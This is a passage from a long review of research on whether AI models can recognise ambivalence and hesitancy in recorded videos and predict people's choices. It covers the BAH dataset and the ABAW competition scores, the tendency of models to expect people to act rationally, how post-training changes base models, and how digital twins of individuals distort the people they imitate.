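Words were the best single channel for detecting ambivalence, both in individual frames and in whole videos. Adding the face and voice to the words made no difference on frames. It helped on whole videos, but those scores come from a crude conversion that labelled each video by the one second rated most likely to show ambivalence.

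Better programs have raised the scores without changing the ranking of the channels. In *Team RAS in 11th ABAW Competition*, Ryumina, Markitantov and colleagues (2026) report scores on the public test videos of 0.721 for words, 0.693 for voice, 0.613 for the face and 0.612 for the whole scene. Combining all four gave 0.741. *HSEmotion Team at the 11th ABAW Challenge* (2026) found no benefit from combining channels, as a program using only the transcript scored 0.734 and the full system scored 0.731.

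This ranking is surprising at first, because the experts reported using all four channels about equally. One likely reason is that people often state their ambivalence outright. Someone who says "I keep meaning to call the dentist" has described the conflict, and recognising it from the words is much like the written tests that language models do well on. Text programs also have the advantage of having already learned from vast amounts of writing, while only 778 videos are available for learning what hesitation looks like. Transcripts also don't vary with lighting, camera angle or the shape of someone's face.

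The transcript may also reveal which question the person was answering. The question about guilty pleasures drew more ambivalence than the others, so a program could raise its score by recognising the topic without detecting any conflict. Testing a program given only the question number would show how large this effect is.

Faces are harder because the program has to know what is normal for each person. González-González and colleagues adapted a face-reading program to each test participant. Without labels for that person, the best method raised the average score on frames from 0.489 to 0.542. With labels, the score reached 0.586. Results varied widely between participants.

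Programs that watch people have a similar weakness outside BAH. In *Modeling dynamic social vision highlights gaps between deep learning and humans*, Garcia, Isik and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 image, video and language models with human viewers of three-second clips of people. Many of the image and video models predicted viewers' judgements of the physical scene as well as the viewers' own consistency allowed, but predicted judgements about actions and social interaction poorly. Language models predicted the latter better from a one-sentence description of each clip, but a person had written each description and so had already picked out what mattered. The study measured how well models match onlookers' ratings of strangers, not whether they detect mixed feelings, and it predates the leading models of 2026.

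### Asking a language model directly

Some researchers test a general model without training it on BAH, which is called *zero-shot* testing. González-González and colleagues did this with Video-LLaVA, a small model that accepts pictures and text. They gave it eight still images from each video and instructed it to answer "Ambivalent" or "Non-Ambivalent".

With no further help, the model answered "Non-Ambivalent" every time and scored 0.283. When the instruction defined ambivalence as wanting change and not wanting it at once, the model scored 0.377, the same as answering "yes" every time. Adding the transcript raised the score to only 0.395 with this definition, but to 0.634 with a simpler one about conflicting feelings towards something. Because the score depends so much on the wording of the definition, it is weak evidence of what the model can perceive, although the best version did beat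 the trained programs in the table.

The lowest of these figures became the official baseline for a public competition in July 2026. One entry, *PRISM-AH* (Chary, Parthiban and colleagues, 2026), reports a score 2.24 times the baseline. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a coin toss would score about 1.7 times the baseline on the public test videos.

Newer models do better. *TellTale* (Al-Tamimi and Rodan, 2026) gave the transcripts to Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and asked it to rate each one from 0 to 100 for ambivalence or hesitancy. With no labelled examples or video, it scored 0.697. *Nuanced Emotion Recognition Based on a Segment-based MLLM Framework Leveraging Qwen3-Omni* (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter model that takes in sound and pictures, trained it further on BAH, and fed it short segments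 because long videos can exceed its limits. It scored 0.675 on a different set of videos, so the two figures can't be compared closely. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026. The results show that an ordinary language model can find much of the signal in the words alone, but leave open what the leading models could do with the full recordings.

### The public challenges

The makers of BAH have run three competitions at the workshop series Affective & Behavior Analysis in-the-Wild (ABAW). Teams train on the public videos, and the organisers score their predictions on a *private test*, a set of videos whose labels the teams never see.

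The 2025 results can't be compared with later ones because teams judged individual frames in 2025 and whole videos in both 2026 competitions (ABAW's *Announcement of 3rd Edition*, 2026). *Conflict-Aware Multimodal Fusion for Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) gives the best 2025 score as a macro F1 of 0.772, which is hard to reconcile with frame baselines of about 0.55. The figure may be a weighted F1, which gives more weight to the more common answer. Answering "no" to every frame of the current test set would give a weighted F1 of about 0.72.

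*Ambivalence/Hesitancy (AH) Video Recognition Challenge* (2026), a summary by LIVIA, the Montreal laboratory behind the dataset, lists the March 2026 scores of all five teams that submitted predictions. The July scores below come from the teams' own papers, so the highest may not be the winner's.

| Competition | Method | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Vote among 15 or more models | 0.727 |
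| March 2026 | Differences between channels, five models combined | 0.715 |
| March 2026 | Face, scene, voice and words, five models combined | 0.714 |
| March 2026 | Qwen3-Omni with further training | 0.675 |
| March 2026 | Differences between channels, including facial muscle movements | 0.536 |
| July 2026 | Words, adjusted by voice, face and scene | 0.782 |
| July 2026 | Words only (*TellTale*) | 0.736 |
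| July 2026 | Conflict between channels, adjusted for each speaker | 0.736 |
| July 2026 | Language model with the experts' codebook | 0.632 |

The rise from 0.727 to 0.782 may overstate progress, because the July competition used 152 new videos from 30 new people. All four July entries in the table scored between one and a half and three points higher on the private test than on the public videos their makers had used to estimate performance, which suggests the new videos were slightly easier. The rules may also have helped, since each team could submit five sets of predictions, see its score after each one and count only the best (ABAW, 2026). With 152 videos, the margin of error is roughly seven points either way, which is wider than the gap between the top two July scores.

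Scores on public data can be very misleading. In *Team LEYA in 10th ABAW Competition*, Ryumina, Axyonov and colleagues (2026), who placed third in March, report that their best single model averaged 0.833 on the public videos but scored 0.652 on the private ones. Combining five models raised the private score to 0.714. When a dataset is this small and a team tries many settings, some will suit the public videos by luck.

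The highest July score, taken at face value, is about four points below the rough human ceiling of 0.83, so the programs may be approaching the limit of what these labels can measure. A better test would need several experts to judge every video.

The text-only entry did well for a system that used no video or sound. Al-Tamimi and Rodan divided each transcript into pieces of three to five seconds and trained a text program to score each piece. Averaging these scores over the video gave a result of 0.648. Relying almost entirely on the most hesitant piece raised it to 0.715, because averaging could hide four seconds of hesitation in 20 seconds of ordinary talk. The final result came from combining this program with a second one and with Qwen3's ratings. They also tried face and voice, but neither improved on the words. They don't rule out visible cues, but conclude that using them probably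 takes more data and programs that follow movement over time.

Ryumina and colleagues' July entry is the best evidence that channels other than text improve recognition. Their text program alone scored 0.742 on the private test, and the full system scored 0.04 higher. That is a difference of only about six of the 152 videos, so the result needs to be replicated.

### Measuring conflict between channels

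If ambivalence appears as a mismatch between what people say and how they look, a program should recognise it well by measuring that mismatch. *Multimodal Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Personalized Digital Health Interventions* (2026) concluded that a component for detecting such conflicts was necessary. The usual method turns each channel into a list of numbers, subtracts one list from another and treats large differences as a sign of conflict.

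The competition results are mixed. In March, the two teams that relied on such differences came second and last. In July, *CF-Net* (2026), which measures conflict after adjusting for each speaker's usual manner, scored 0.736, the same as the entry that used only words.

Rankings can't show how much the method of measuring conflict matters, because the entries differ in many other ways. In *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition*, Kumar, Mishra and Lone (2026) changed only that method and kept the rest of the system fixed. One version subtracted the lists, another separated what the channels shared from what was particular to each, and a third put the lists side by side. The choice of method affected the score less than retraining the same system from a different random starting point did, and no version was consistently best.

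Chary and colleagues found something similar with a language model. They gave it the transcript, the experts' list of cues, and a summary of the moments when a smaller program had detected the most hesitation, including details of the voice. The model improved the smaller program's score from 0.583 to 0.607. The improvement disappeared without the list of cues but was slightly larger without the summary. The model's size also mattered, since a 7-billion-parameter version gave no improvement.

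These results are stronger evidence against the current way of measuring conflict between channels than against the idea of looking for it. Subtracting one channel's list of numbers from another's reveals an emotional mismatch only if the numbers in both lists represent the same feelings, and a few hundred videos may be too few for a model to learn that correspondence. Many episodes of ambivalence also contain no mismatch between channels.

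### The missing "um"

The transcripts lack some of the most useful evidence. The experts noted filler sounds such as "um" more often than any other language cue, but OpenAI's Whisper, which produced the transcripts, was built to give clean, readable text and tends to leave them out. Kumar and colleagues found a filler word in only 7% of the transcripts. If Ruth says "I'm, um... definitely stopping", the app may receive "I'm definitely stopping", which sounds more resolute.

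Whisper records when each stretch of speech starts and ends, so a deleted "um" still leaves a gap. Kumar and colleagues calculated 16 measures from these gaps, including the length of the pause just before a word like "but". An earlier version of their paper, *Simple Features and Honest Calibration for Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition in Video* (2026), used the gaps alone to rank videos by how likely they were to be positive. The ranking had an average precision of 0.718, compared with about 0.61 for a random order. The gaps were the strongest signal apart from the words themselves, and their errors overlapped little with those of the other channels, but adding them to the full system did not yet raise its score.

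Simple counts also worked well on the words. Eleven measures, such as how often a speaker hedges, repeats a word or says "but", had an average precision of 0.800, compared with 0.811 for a trained language model. Most of what the language model detected in these transcripts may therefore be habits of speech that simple counts can measure.

### What these scores mean for an app

People often hedge even when they feel no conflict. "I think I usually make coffee first," for example, contains a hedge but no ambivalence. *Modality Discrepancy Transformer for Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) argues that programs relying on text detect too much ambivalence for this reason.

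*Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio–Text Cross-Attention* (2026) describes a program that uses voice and words to detect ambivalence and hesitancy. The program scored a macro F1 of 0.702 on the public test. It found 258 of the 318 videos that showed ambivalence or hesitancy (81%), but also flagged 86 of the 207 that did not (42%).

Those proportions would be much less useful in Ruth's app. The BAH questions were designed to provoke mixed feelings, so most of the test videos show ambivalence. Suppose Ruth records 1,000 short check-ins and sounds ambivalent in 100 of them. At the same error rates, the program would flag 81 of those and 374 of the others, so more than four alerts in five would be false. Developers could raise the program's threshold for flagging a check-in, but it would then miss more real cases. False alerts matter little if the app responds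 with a gentle question, but a chatbot that keeps telling a determined person that she sounds unsure might do harm.

### What observers can know

All these scores treat the experts' labels as correct. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) gave a strong reason to doubt such labels. They reviewed the research on six common emotions and concluded that facial movements don't reliably indicate them. Angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but they often don't, and people also scowl for other reasons. How people express a feeling varies with the culture, the situation and the individual. Someone who infers anger from a scowl will therefore often be wrong, and so will a program trained on that person's judgements.

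This criticism applies less to BAH than to a collection of photographs labelled "angry" or "sad". BAH's codebook defines no standard facial expression for ambivalence. The experts compared people with their own usual manner and could hear what they said. A person who says "I love it but I wish I'd stop" has reported mixed feelings herself. The criticism applies most to episodes where the experts relied on a glance or a pressed lip.

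Three experts with the same training can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not refute the objection. The poor performance of face-reading programs does not confirm it either. The programs were built to predict the experts' labels, which partly depended on faces, so the poor results reflect the programs and the amount of data as much as any lack of information in the face.

The participants could have provided a check on the experts' labels. After each question they had the option of rating their emotional response on a five-point scale, but the researchers did not use these ratings as labels. A single scale can't distinguish mixed feelings from indifference, so separate ratings of how much a person wants to do something and how much they want to avoid it would be more informative. If programs trained on the experts' labels could also predict those ratings for new people, they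 would be detecting something about the speaker's state of mind. Without such a test, a macro F1 of 0.78 shows only that a program often agrees with a trained observer about whether someone seems ambivalent.

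## Choice experiments: do models expect people to be rational

Choice experiments compare a model's forecast with what people chose, so they don't depend on observers' labels. Most of them use small sums of money or simple games, which are very different from Ruth's Fridays, but they can show whether a model forecasts more rational behaviour than people show.

Suppose an experimenter offers people either $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. An option's *expected value* is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The certain option has an expected value of $5 and the gamble 0.5 × $12 = $6, so someone who always follows expected value takes the gamble. Researchers in this field usually call that choice rational, but this is a narrow use of the word, since a person who always prefers a certain $5 to this gamble has a stable ranking and isn't inconsistent. If 60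 people in 100 take the $5, a forecaster who expects everybody to maximise expected value will predict 0% instead of 60%.

### Forecasting choices between gambles

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked five models to predict choices of this kind. They took the human answers from *choices13k*, in which at least 15 people answered each of about 13,000 problems five times. They used the 9,831 problems that stated all the probabilities and gave participants feedback.

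The models either answered immediately or were told to think step by step first. The table shows how strongly their forecasts correlated with people's choices, and with those of a rule that always picks the option with the higher expected value. Claude 3 Opus was tested only on the step-by-step version because of the cost.

| Model | People: immediate | People: step by step | Expected value: immediate | Expected value: step by step |
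|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated with the expected-value rule at only 0.48. The accompanying error figures imply that people chose the option with the higher expected value about 74% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted that choice 97% of the time when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning brought the predictions much closer to expected value but only a little closer to what people chose, likely because a model that writes out its steps calculates both expected values and then chooses the option with the larger one.

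Immediate answers had a different fault. GPT-4 Turbo's fitted a pattern in which it usually weighed the probabilities properly but sometimes ignored them altogether.

The design of the test may exaggerate the problem. The researchers told the models that the person wanted to get as many dollars as possible, which encourages them to calculate. In the step-by-step forecasts, the models also named a single option, so they could not predict a 60–40 split. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for percentages instead, its average squared error fell from 0.164 to 0.128, but its forecasts still correlated with expected value at 0.85.

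Participants received a tenth of any winnings as a bonus and paid nothing if the result was negative, so an even chance of winning or losing $20 had an expected value of zero but an expected bonus of $1. Some choices that look irrational by the researchers' rule may therefore have been sensible ways to earn more.

These flaws don't explain one of the follow-up results. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to forecast a monkey's choices instead of a person's, the correlation between its forecasts and expected value fell from about 0.97 to 0.87, while the correlation with people's actual choices rose from about 0.54 to 0.63. GPT-4o could therefore produce forecasts closer to human choices than the ones it gave when asked about people.

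Newer models also follow expected value closely when they choose for themselves. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 or more with those of a perfect maximiser. People's choices correlated at 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles that tend to draw people away from expected value. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between models. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99.2% of the time when its expected value was higher and 2.6% of the time when it was lower. But a model's own choices don't show what it would forecast for people, because a model that always maximises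 expected value could still predict that most people don't.

### People overrate each other's rationality

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from a person's choice to what they want. They used 47 choices from a 2017 experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues. In one, somebody takes a bag holding a single black sweet over a bag holding four sweets of other colours, which strongly suggests that they like black sweets. In another, there is only one bag to take, so the choice reveals nothing. People had ranked all 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked the target sweet, and the models ranked them by comparing them in pairs.

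With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's and at 0.95 with a calculation that treats the chooser as rational apart from random error, as in the Boltzmann model. People's ranking correlated with that calculation at 0.98. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, GPT-4o's ranking correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the best rational calculation (0.74).

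People often depart from expected value themselves but interpret other people's choices as rational. They make a similar mistake when predicting those choices. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people underestimated how strongly others would seek or avoid risk.

The models' error may come partly from human expectations about how people behave. Models learn from what people write about one another, and editors often remove slips of logic from published text. In post-training, raters may also reward replies that match their own expectations of people. Liu and colleagues offer these as hypotheses and did not test them. They also didn't collect people's forecasts for the same gambles, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o overrates human rationality more than people do. Inherited expectations alone would not explain why telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised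 its correlation with expected value from 0.28 to 0.94.

If people share the error, they will be poor at noticing it. A developer who reads a model's forecast that Ruth will keep her resolution on Friday may believe it for the same reason the model produced it. The sweets task can't detect such a mistake because it has no record of what the choosers actually liked.

### Base models and the assistants made from them

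Comparing a base model with the assistant that developers made from it can show what post-training contributes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using *Psych-201*, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. Each transcript records the instructions and everything one participant saw and did in a session. In one published example, the participant has to press one key for real English words and another for invented ones, and wrongly classifies "seaplane" as invented.

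The researchers ran each model through the transcripts and recorded the probability it gave to every response a person had made. Their measure, the *negative log-likelihood*, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the responses. Lower is better. A model that gave the participant a 50% chance of rejecting "seaplane" gets a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it a 1% chance gets 4.6, so a model has to allow for human mistakes to score well.

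Assistants trained to follow instructions did worse than their base models by an average of d = 0.11, where d is the difference in penalty divided by the typical spread of penalties. The loss was 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. All three effects are below 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small, but the base model did better in almost every comparison. The loss appeared in every kind of experiment and was largest in those about language and reasoning.

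The gap also widened in successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. For instruction training, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models got better at predicting people. The widening gap means that post-training now loses more of the base model's ability to predict people. It doesn't prove that new assistants predict people worse than old ones did, because each assistant is compared with its own base model.

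An obvious explanation is that post-training makes models less random, while people remain erratic. To see how to test this, suppose again that 60 out of 100 people take the certain $5, and consider three forecasters.

| Chance given to taking the $5 | Correct if it names the likelier option | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 40% | 1.42 |

If post-training only made a model more certain, the model would move from the first row to the second. Its penalty would rise, but it would name the right option just as often. In the experiments with a fixed set of options, however, Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models also named the right option less often. Post-training must therefore have changed some of the answers the models considered most likely, as in the third row. Greater certainty may still account for part of the loss.

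The researchers suggest that base models learn the habits and biases in human writing, and that training for correct answers overwrites them. An assistant that gives "seaplane" a low chance of rejection may be answering the question correctly. Psych-201 measures how well a model continues a record of human behaviour, so a low score doesn't prove that the model would fail if asked what people get wrong.

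### Where post-training helps

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested that possibility as part of a comparison of 120 base models with their post-trained versions. Their main data were 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that shrinks over time. In another, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product's quality, and a buyer who may already have caught the seller lying decides whether to believe the description. The table shows the number of comparisons in which each version's forecasts correlated better with people's decisions, excluding pairs that gave unusable or very poor forecasts.

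| What people were deciding | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Moves in games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models kept their advantage in the longer games even when the prompt explicitly asked for a prediction of what a human would do. With that wording, they won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation, so misunderstanding the task is unlikely to explain the result for those games.

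The base models' advantage depended on the players having a history. In the first round of the bargaining game, the post-trained models won by 61 to 32, but from the second round the base models won by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues explain that people start close to textbook behaviour, then begin to retaliate, return favours and bluff. Raters rarely reward this behaviour in an assistant, so post-training makes models less likely to forecast it. In the one-round games, people stayed fairly close to game theory's predictions, and the post-trained models' forecasts were closer to those predictions than the base models' were.

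Differences in method may explain why the lottery result seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, who found a loss in every kind of experiment. The two studies used different measures, and log-likelihood, unlike correlation, penalizes a model for being too certain. Shapira and colleagues also presented each lottery alone, while a Psych-201 transcript includes the participant's earlier responses. Base models' advantage may lie mainly in picking up a person's pattern from a long record. The lottery result is also compatible with Liu and colleagues' findings, because a forecast can overrate people's rationality and still be better than a base model's.

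For Ruth's app, the games with a history are probably the closer comparison, because whether she buys on Friday may depend on last Friday, her sister's remark and how many reminders she has already ignored. But neither study observed anybody like her. Psych-201 includes choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, but most of its tasks are laboratory exercises in which participants have little at stake. Both studies also had to use models whose developers publish the base version, so they don't cover the GPT, Claude and Gemini models that most people use.

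### Personal details and training on human choices

Binz and colleagues added a persona before the transcript, giving facts about the participant such as age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses or questionnaire results. This barely helped the predictions, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02. The effect was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

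One likely reason is that the transcript already contains better evidence. Once a model has read 50 of a participant's choices, knowing that she is 35 and German adds little. This result covers only short descriptions, so it doesn't show how well digital twins built from much richer records would do.

Training on human choices helped much more. Binz and other researchers made *Centaur* by further training a language model on the predecessor of Psych-201, which contained over 10 million responses from about 60,000 people in 160 tasks (Pirolli, 2025, *Not Even Wrong*). This training improved the model's predictions of people's behaviour on tasks outside the training data by d = 0.28. With a standard error of 0.10, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Similarly, *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) found that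 GPT-4o, after training on people's choices, predicted them better than models that incorporated psychological theories of risk.

The damage therefore comes from what developers usually reward in post-training, and further training with a different goal can bring improvement instead. A company could use one model to forecast what Ruth will do and another to talk to her.

Centaur's success has not settled whether it understands people. Pirolli argues that it is a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) illustrates the objection with a two-stage task in which some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduces the human mixture of the two strategies but has no explicit mechanism for planning. The lack of such a mechanism matters if developers want to know *why* Ruth buys cigarettes, or what she would do in a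 situation unlike any in the data, but it matters less if they only need a forecast for next Friday.

### Typical answers and the spread around them

A model can match people's average results and still miss how much they vary. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, compared GPT-4o and two Claude models with people selling items at auction. In each of 60 rounds, the seller set a reserve price, the lowest bid they would accept. If the highest bid reached it, the buyer paid the reserve price or the second-highest bid, whichever was higher.

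The models earned 33.0 to 34.5 a round and people earned 32.8, but people's reserve prices varied two to three times as much, with a standard deviation of 23.2 compared with 7.6 to 11.7 for the models. Showing the models part of a real seller's record reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary for businesses, describes the models as matching human accuracy but not human noise. The similar profits are weak evidence of similar behaviour, because the bids usually affect the price more than the reserve does.

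People's prices vary because there are lasting differences between sellers and because each seller changes prices from round to round. Only the round-to-round changes are noise in the sense used for Ruth's survey answers, and some of them may be learning. Making a model's output more random does not reliably reproduce either kind of variation. Feng and colleagues found that the randomness setting made little difference. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found the same in a language task, and argues that repeated answers from one model vary around a single judgement, while people's interpretations differ.

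*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares AI models' choices with those of applicants in a real hiring process. Applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one, such as working from home, at various wages. As the flexible job's relative pay fell, more of them gradually chose the standard one, because some valued flexibility more than others. Language models switched abruptly at a particular wage. *Decision models*, a new kind of AI model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, reproduced the gradual shift better. In a household spending survey, six of the eight language models matched the spread of human answers less well than a forecast that gave every answer equal probability.

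A model can forecast individual choices well even if its answers vary less than people's do. If 60 people in 100 take the $5 and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, the most accurate forecast is that each person takes it, which is right 60% of the time. A forecaster who predicts the $5 at random 60% of the time reproduces the spread but is right only 52% of the time. Lack of variety becomes a problem when researchers use a model's answers in place of a population's, or when an app treats the most likely answer as certain.

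### Frontier models asked to predict people

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on predicting the answers and moves of particular people. One set of tasks used a personality questionnaire with five answer options per question, so guessing would score about 20%. The best model scored 32.4% when given only facts such as the person's age and gender. The best score rose to 43.1% when models were also given the person's earlier answers, and to 49.0% when they were given all the other answers. This supports the idea that a record of someone's responses is more useful than a description of the person. We can't tell how close 49% is to the best achievable score without knowing how often these people would repeat their own answers.

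When models had to predict a person's next move in a game from the earlier rounds, the best model was wrong by an average of 17.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The leading general models also showed only 53% to 70% of the spread in human answers. Centaur showed 93% and ranked second at matching the spread of answers across a population. Despite its gain on new laboratory tasks, however, it ranked 18th of 20 at predicting individuals.

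*Chiron*, a model from November 2026, did better on individuals. Ye, Huo and colleagues trained it on questionnaires, personal writing and results from social science experiments (*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, 2026). Its average accuracy across 29 kinds of behaviour was 50.4%, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for frontier language models. Its effect sizes were also much closer to those found in real experiments. Researchers usually measure an effect relative to the spread of people's answers, so a model that understates the spread tends to exaggerate the effect.

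These benchmarks compare forecasts with what people did, but not with what a perfectly rational person would have done. They show that frontier models still make large errors about individuals, but not how much of the error comes from overestimating people's rationality, as GPT-4o did in 2024. Repeating the gamble forecasts with current models and with human forecasters would help to answer that.

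## Simulating particular people with language models

A digital twin has far more information about one person than the models in most choice experiments do. Some studies have found that twins come close to the people they imitate, while others have found barely any improvement over a guess about the average person. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured closeness.

### Two favourable results

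Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for a different project and adding its own follow-up questions. The script covered people's life stories and their views on matters such as policing. To create each twin, the researchers put the person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into GPT-4o's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

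The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and did so again two weeks later. The twins matched the participants' answers 68.85% of the time, while the participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the paper's best-known result, that the twins were 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers.

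This division accounts for the human ceiling, but the scale also has a floor, because random guessing would match about 27% of the answers, or 33% after the same division. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%, so the interview added 14 points. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the twins still scored 79%, and when they reduced the transcripts to bullet points, the twins scored 83%. The second result suggests that the twins' accuracy depended on what people had said and hardly at all on how they had said it.

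Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can predict how an experiment affects people on average. They collected 70 survey experiments that other researchers had run on representative samples of Americans. In a typical experiment, different groups read different versions of a message, and the effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of an imagined respondent, one version of the material and the question, then averaged its answers for each version and compared the averages. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

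*Nature* published a later version, led by Ashokkumar, in 2026. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so it can't come simply from memorised results. It was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of experts' forecasts. In a commentary on the paper, the economist Bickley points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on a doubled forecast would recruit about a quarter of the people required.

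A model can forecast an average without any information about Ruth. If a message about lung disease raises her wish to quit by ten points and lowers another smoker's by four, a model that predicts a rise of three points for both predicts the average correctly but is wrong about each person. The experiments in *Nature* therefore support using models to choose between messages, but they don't show that a model can imitate a particular person.

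### Nineteen new studies

*Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset for building twins. More than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their personality, mental abilities, finances and other topics. Twins built from these records reproduced answers that the researchers had held back with about 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. The 88% is close to the 85% from the interviews.

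Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then gave the twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people to 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods, and 1,784 took part. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given one person's full record, and it answered the same questions as that person. The studies measured 164 outcomes that the researchers had listed in advance.

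They scored the twins in two ways. *Accuracy* is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a twin answers 6 and the person answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7, the twin is off by one of six possible steps, so its accuracy is 83%. *Correlation*, calculated separately for each outcome, shows whether people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers.

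| What the forecaster knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and answered at random | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing, but used the language model | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than the 73% scored by a model that knows nothing about the person, and random answers score 63%. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The full record did improve the correlation, but 0.20 is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

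The full record can help twins rank people correctly without making their individual answers more accurate. Suppose two women of the same age and background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based only on demographics answer 3 for both, so each is off by one point. Twins based on the full records answer 3 and 5, which puts the women in the right order, but each answer is still off by one point.

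Papers also calculate correlations in different ways. According to Peng and colleagues, Park and colleagues' method for personality and games correlates a twin's answers with the person's across questions, one person at a time. This correlation can be high even if the twin has no information about the person, because nearly everybody gives higher answers to some questions than to others. Those differences between questions don't raise a correlation calculated across people within one question.

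### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five patterns in the twins' errors. The first two concern how little the twins differed from one another. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes (*insufficient individuation*). On average, the twins' answers were 25.2% of the scale away from the person's, but 17.5% away from those of the model with no information about the person. They were closer still, at 13.2%, to the answers of twins built from demographics alone, which the researchers interpret as *stereotyping*.

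These distances probably make the twins look worse than they are. A person's answer includes noise that no twin could predict, while two versions of the same model share its tendencies. Even a fairly good twin of Ruth might therefore be closer to the model's generic answer than to the answer Ruth gave that day.

A third distortion is *representation bias*, in which the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. *Ideological bias* is a tendency to err in one direction. The twins' answers were more trusting of other people and more accepting of hiring algorithms than their counterparts' answers, and they rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. The twins also reported using TikTok and Netflix less. People make a similar error when they want to look good, and correlations were lower on questions with an obvious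 socially desirable answer. An app that asked Ruth's twin how many cigarettes she smokes might get a lower number than Ruth would give.

The last distortion, *hyper-rationality*, extends the finding that models often predict that people will choose sensibly. The twins tended to correctly answer factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong. They also did not show the *attraction effect*, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. The twins did show a strong *default effect*, a tendency to accept whatever option is already selected, in a famous published experiment, but none in a newly designed one. The researchers attribute this difference to the famous result being in the training data. If so, a twin may reproduce a human bias from published descriptions of an experiment but choose rationally when the situation is new.

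### The average, the person and the noise

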